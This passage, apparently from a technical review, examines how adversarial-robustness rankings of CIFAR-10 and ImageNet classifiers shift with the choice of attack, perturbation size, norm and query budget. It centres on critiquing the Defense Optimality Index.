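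This is strong evidence that good attacks agree about adversarially trained networks, but the two sets are not independent, since both use versions of automatic PGD. The agreement may also be weaker on other collections of networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports a rank correlation of only 0.64 between AutoAttack and its own robustness test across a large collection of image classifiers. AutoAttack reduced the average robustness score from 0.20 to 0.04, which left most networks close to zero, with only small differences to rank them by.

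### Crossing curves

A network's rank can also change with the chosen perturbation size. Suppose network P has distances of 0.4, 0.4 and 1.6 on three images, while network Q has a distance of 0.7 on all three. At size 0.5, P still classifies one image correctly and Q all three. At size 1, P still classifies one correctly and Q none. Their robustness curves cross at 0.7, so neither network is more robust at every size.

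In 2020, Risse and colleagues compared four robust training methods on CIFAR-10 networks. Ordinary adversarial training did best at an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255, but the order was different under two other combinations of norm and perturbation size.

Scionis and colleagues found that two CIFAR-10 networks swapped rank as ℓ2 perturbations grew. At the standard limit of 0.5, a network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations kept 70.3% accuracy, while one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together kept 58.9%. At larger sizes, the second network was more accurate. On ImageNet, they found only one pair of networks whose ranking under ℓ∞ perturbations reversed beyond the standard limit of 4/255.

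To see how much the choice of perturbation size matters, they recomputed AutoAttack's ranking at ten sizes. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places, and in ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two. Some movement is unavoidable, because the networks rank by ordinary accuracy when the perturbation size is near zero, and almost all of them have zero accuracy when it is very large.

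These shifts in rank look larger than the underlying differences in accuracy. At the ℓ2 limit of 0.5, five of the CIFAR-10 networks were within 1.6 percentage points of one another under AutoAttack, so a small change in accuracy could move one of them several places. Rankings also change less when the perturbation sizes are closer together. *GREAT Score* (2023) compares AutoAttack's rankings of CIFAR-10 networks at sizes of 0.3 and 0.7 and finds a rank correlation of 0.95, which among 20 networks corresponds to a typical shift of about two places.

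The choice of images can also affect how networks rank. On ImageNet, *GREAT Score* reports a rank correlation of 0.6 between AutoAttack's results on the test set and its results on artificially generated images. A similar correlation between two attacks would therefore be weak evidence that the attacks themselves disagree if they had used different images.

### The Defense Optimality Index

To avoid choosing a size, Scionis and colleagues propose a score that covers the whole curve. For each image, they take the largest distance that any of the networks achieved under the ensemble. These distances define the "defense frontier", the robustness curve of an imaginary network that matches the most robust real one on every image. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is then

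DOI = (area under the network's curve) / (area under the defense frontier).

For P and Q, the largest distances on the three images are 0.7, 0.7 and 1.6, which average 1.0. The area under each curve is the network's average distance, which is 0.8 for P and 0.7 for Q. Their scores are therefore 80% and 70%, although Q classifies more images correctly at every perturbation size from 0.4 up to 0.7.

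Every network's DOI has the same denominator, so ranking networks by the DOI is the same as ranking them by average distance. Adding a very robust network to the comparison can lower all the other scores, but it cannot change their order. Because the score is based on an average, a few images with very large distances can decide the result, as the third image does for P, and robustness to obvious perturbations counts as much as robustness to invisible ones.

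This choice changes how real networks rank. A CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ1 perturbations ranks 14th in ℓ2 at size 0.5 under the largest ensemble, but third by the DOI. Across all 20 networks, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.80, even though they come from the same attacks, images and norm. Scionis and colleagues advise users to look at the part of the curve that matters for their purpose.

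Giving the attacks more queries changed the DOI rankings very little. Six of the eight rankings (two datasets, four norms) were identical at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. The other two were on CIFAR-10, where two nearly tied networks swapped places in ℓ1 and a few networks moved slightly in ℓ0.

One of the ℓ0 changes shows how uneven attack errors affect a ranking. At 4,000 queries, the ensemble had only 91.1% optimality on a network trained against ℓ0 perturbations, the lowest of the 30 networks in that norm, and the network ranked third. At 12,000 queries, the ensemble found smaller perturbations, optimality rose to 98.2%, and the network fell to fourth. The weaker search had ranked the network only one place too high.

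Scionis and colleagues also suggest using the smaller ensembles to reject weak networks early. If a new network's curve after 4,000 queries already lies entirely below an established network's curve after 12,000, they argue that nothing can reverse the result, because more queries can only lower the new network's curve. This assumes that the established network's curve stays fixed, but that curve is also only an upper estimate, and a stronger attack could lower it below the new network's.

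### When the norm changes

The norm matters far more than the query budget. The table gives rank correlations between the published DOI rankings at 12,000 queries.

| Norms compared | CIFAR-10, 20 networks | ImageNet, 10 networks |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 and ℓ1 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| ℓ0 and ℓ2 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| ℓ0 and ℓ∞ | −0.36 | 0.87 |
| ℓ1 and ℓ2 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | −0.01 | 0.85 |
| ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 0.05 | 0.90 |

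On CIFAR-10, the networks' ranking in ℓ2 is almost useless for predicting their ranking in ℓ∞. Three networks come last in both, and without them the correlation is −0.55. An accurate ℓ2 attack and an accurate ℓ∞ attack would therefore rank most of these networks differently.

Much of this disagreement comes from training. Twelve of the CIFAR-10 networks were trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, four against ℓ2, two against ℓ0, one against ℓ1, and one against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together. Networks tend to do well in the norm they were trained for. Two real networks, ResNet-18s from the same researchers, behave like the linear classifiers A and B. The one trained for ℓ2 scores 82.0% in ℓ2 and 54.5% in ℓ∞, while the one trained for ℓ∞ scores 56.4% in ℓ2 and 70.7% in ℓ∞.

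All ten ImageNet networks were trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, which may be why their rankings agree so well. They also differ more in robustness, with ℓ2 scores from 24% to 86%, so a change of norm is less likely to reorder them.

Even networks trained for the same norm can rank differently in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Among the twelve CIFAR-10 networks trained for ℓ∞, the correlation between the two rankings rises only to 0.46. The network ranked first in ℓ∞ is tenth of the twelve in ℓ2. Many of these networks have similar ℓ2 scores, so their ℓ2 order is less stable.

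### What the ensembles leave out

The pool of attacks that Scionis and colleagues used does not include C&W, DeepFool or BIM, so their results do not show how those three would rank the 30 networks. Some attacks in the pool, such as DDN and automatic PGD, are closely related to the three. But the ensembles combine several attacks with many restarts, so their near-perfect agreement with AutoAttack is weak evidence of how one attack with default settings would rank the networks.

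AttackBench's scores give some idea of how likely each attack is to rank networks in the wrong order. An error that is the same on every network doesn't change the order, so the variation in an attack's scores matters more than their average. Of the three attacks, DeepFool had the most variable ℓ2 scores across the five CIFAR-10 networks, so it is the most likely to misrank networks, at least without a line search and on networks with unusual defences.

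Sheatsley and colleagues found that an attack's accuracy can depend on whether the network was adversarially trained, so comparing a defended network with an undefended one is especially risky.

Every attack in the pool also follows the network's gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles do not faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients or contain non-differentiable parts. Such a defence could get a high DOI simply because all the attacks failed in the same way. More queries would not necessarily reveal the mistake, so a ranking that stays the same from 4,000 to 12,000 queries could still be wrong. Scionis and colleagues suggest adding gradient-free attacks, which their method allows because it needs only a distance for each image.

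*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) provides data for a broader test: robust accuracies under different attacks and perturbation sizes for every unique architecture in NAS-Bench-201, a standard collection of small image classifiers. Its published rank correlations compare accuracy under attack with ordinary accuracy. Correlating accuracies between attacks, at the same norm and perturbation size, would show how much the ranking of a large set of related networks depends on the attack.
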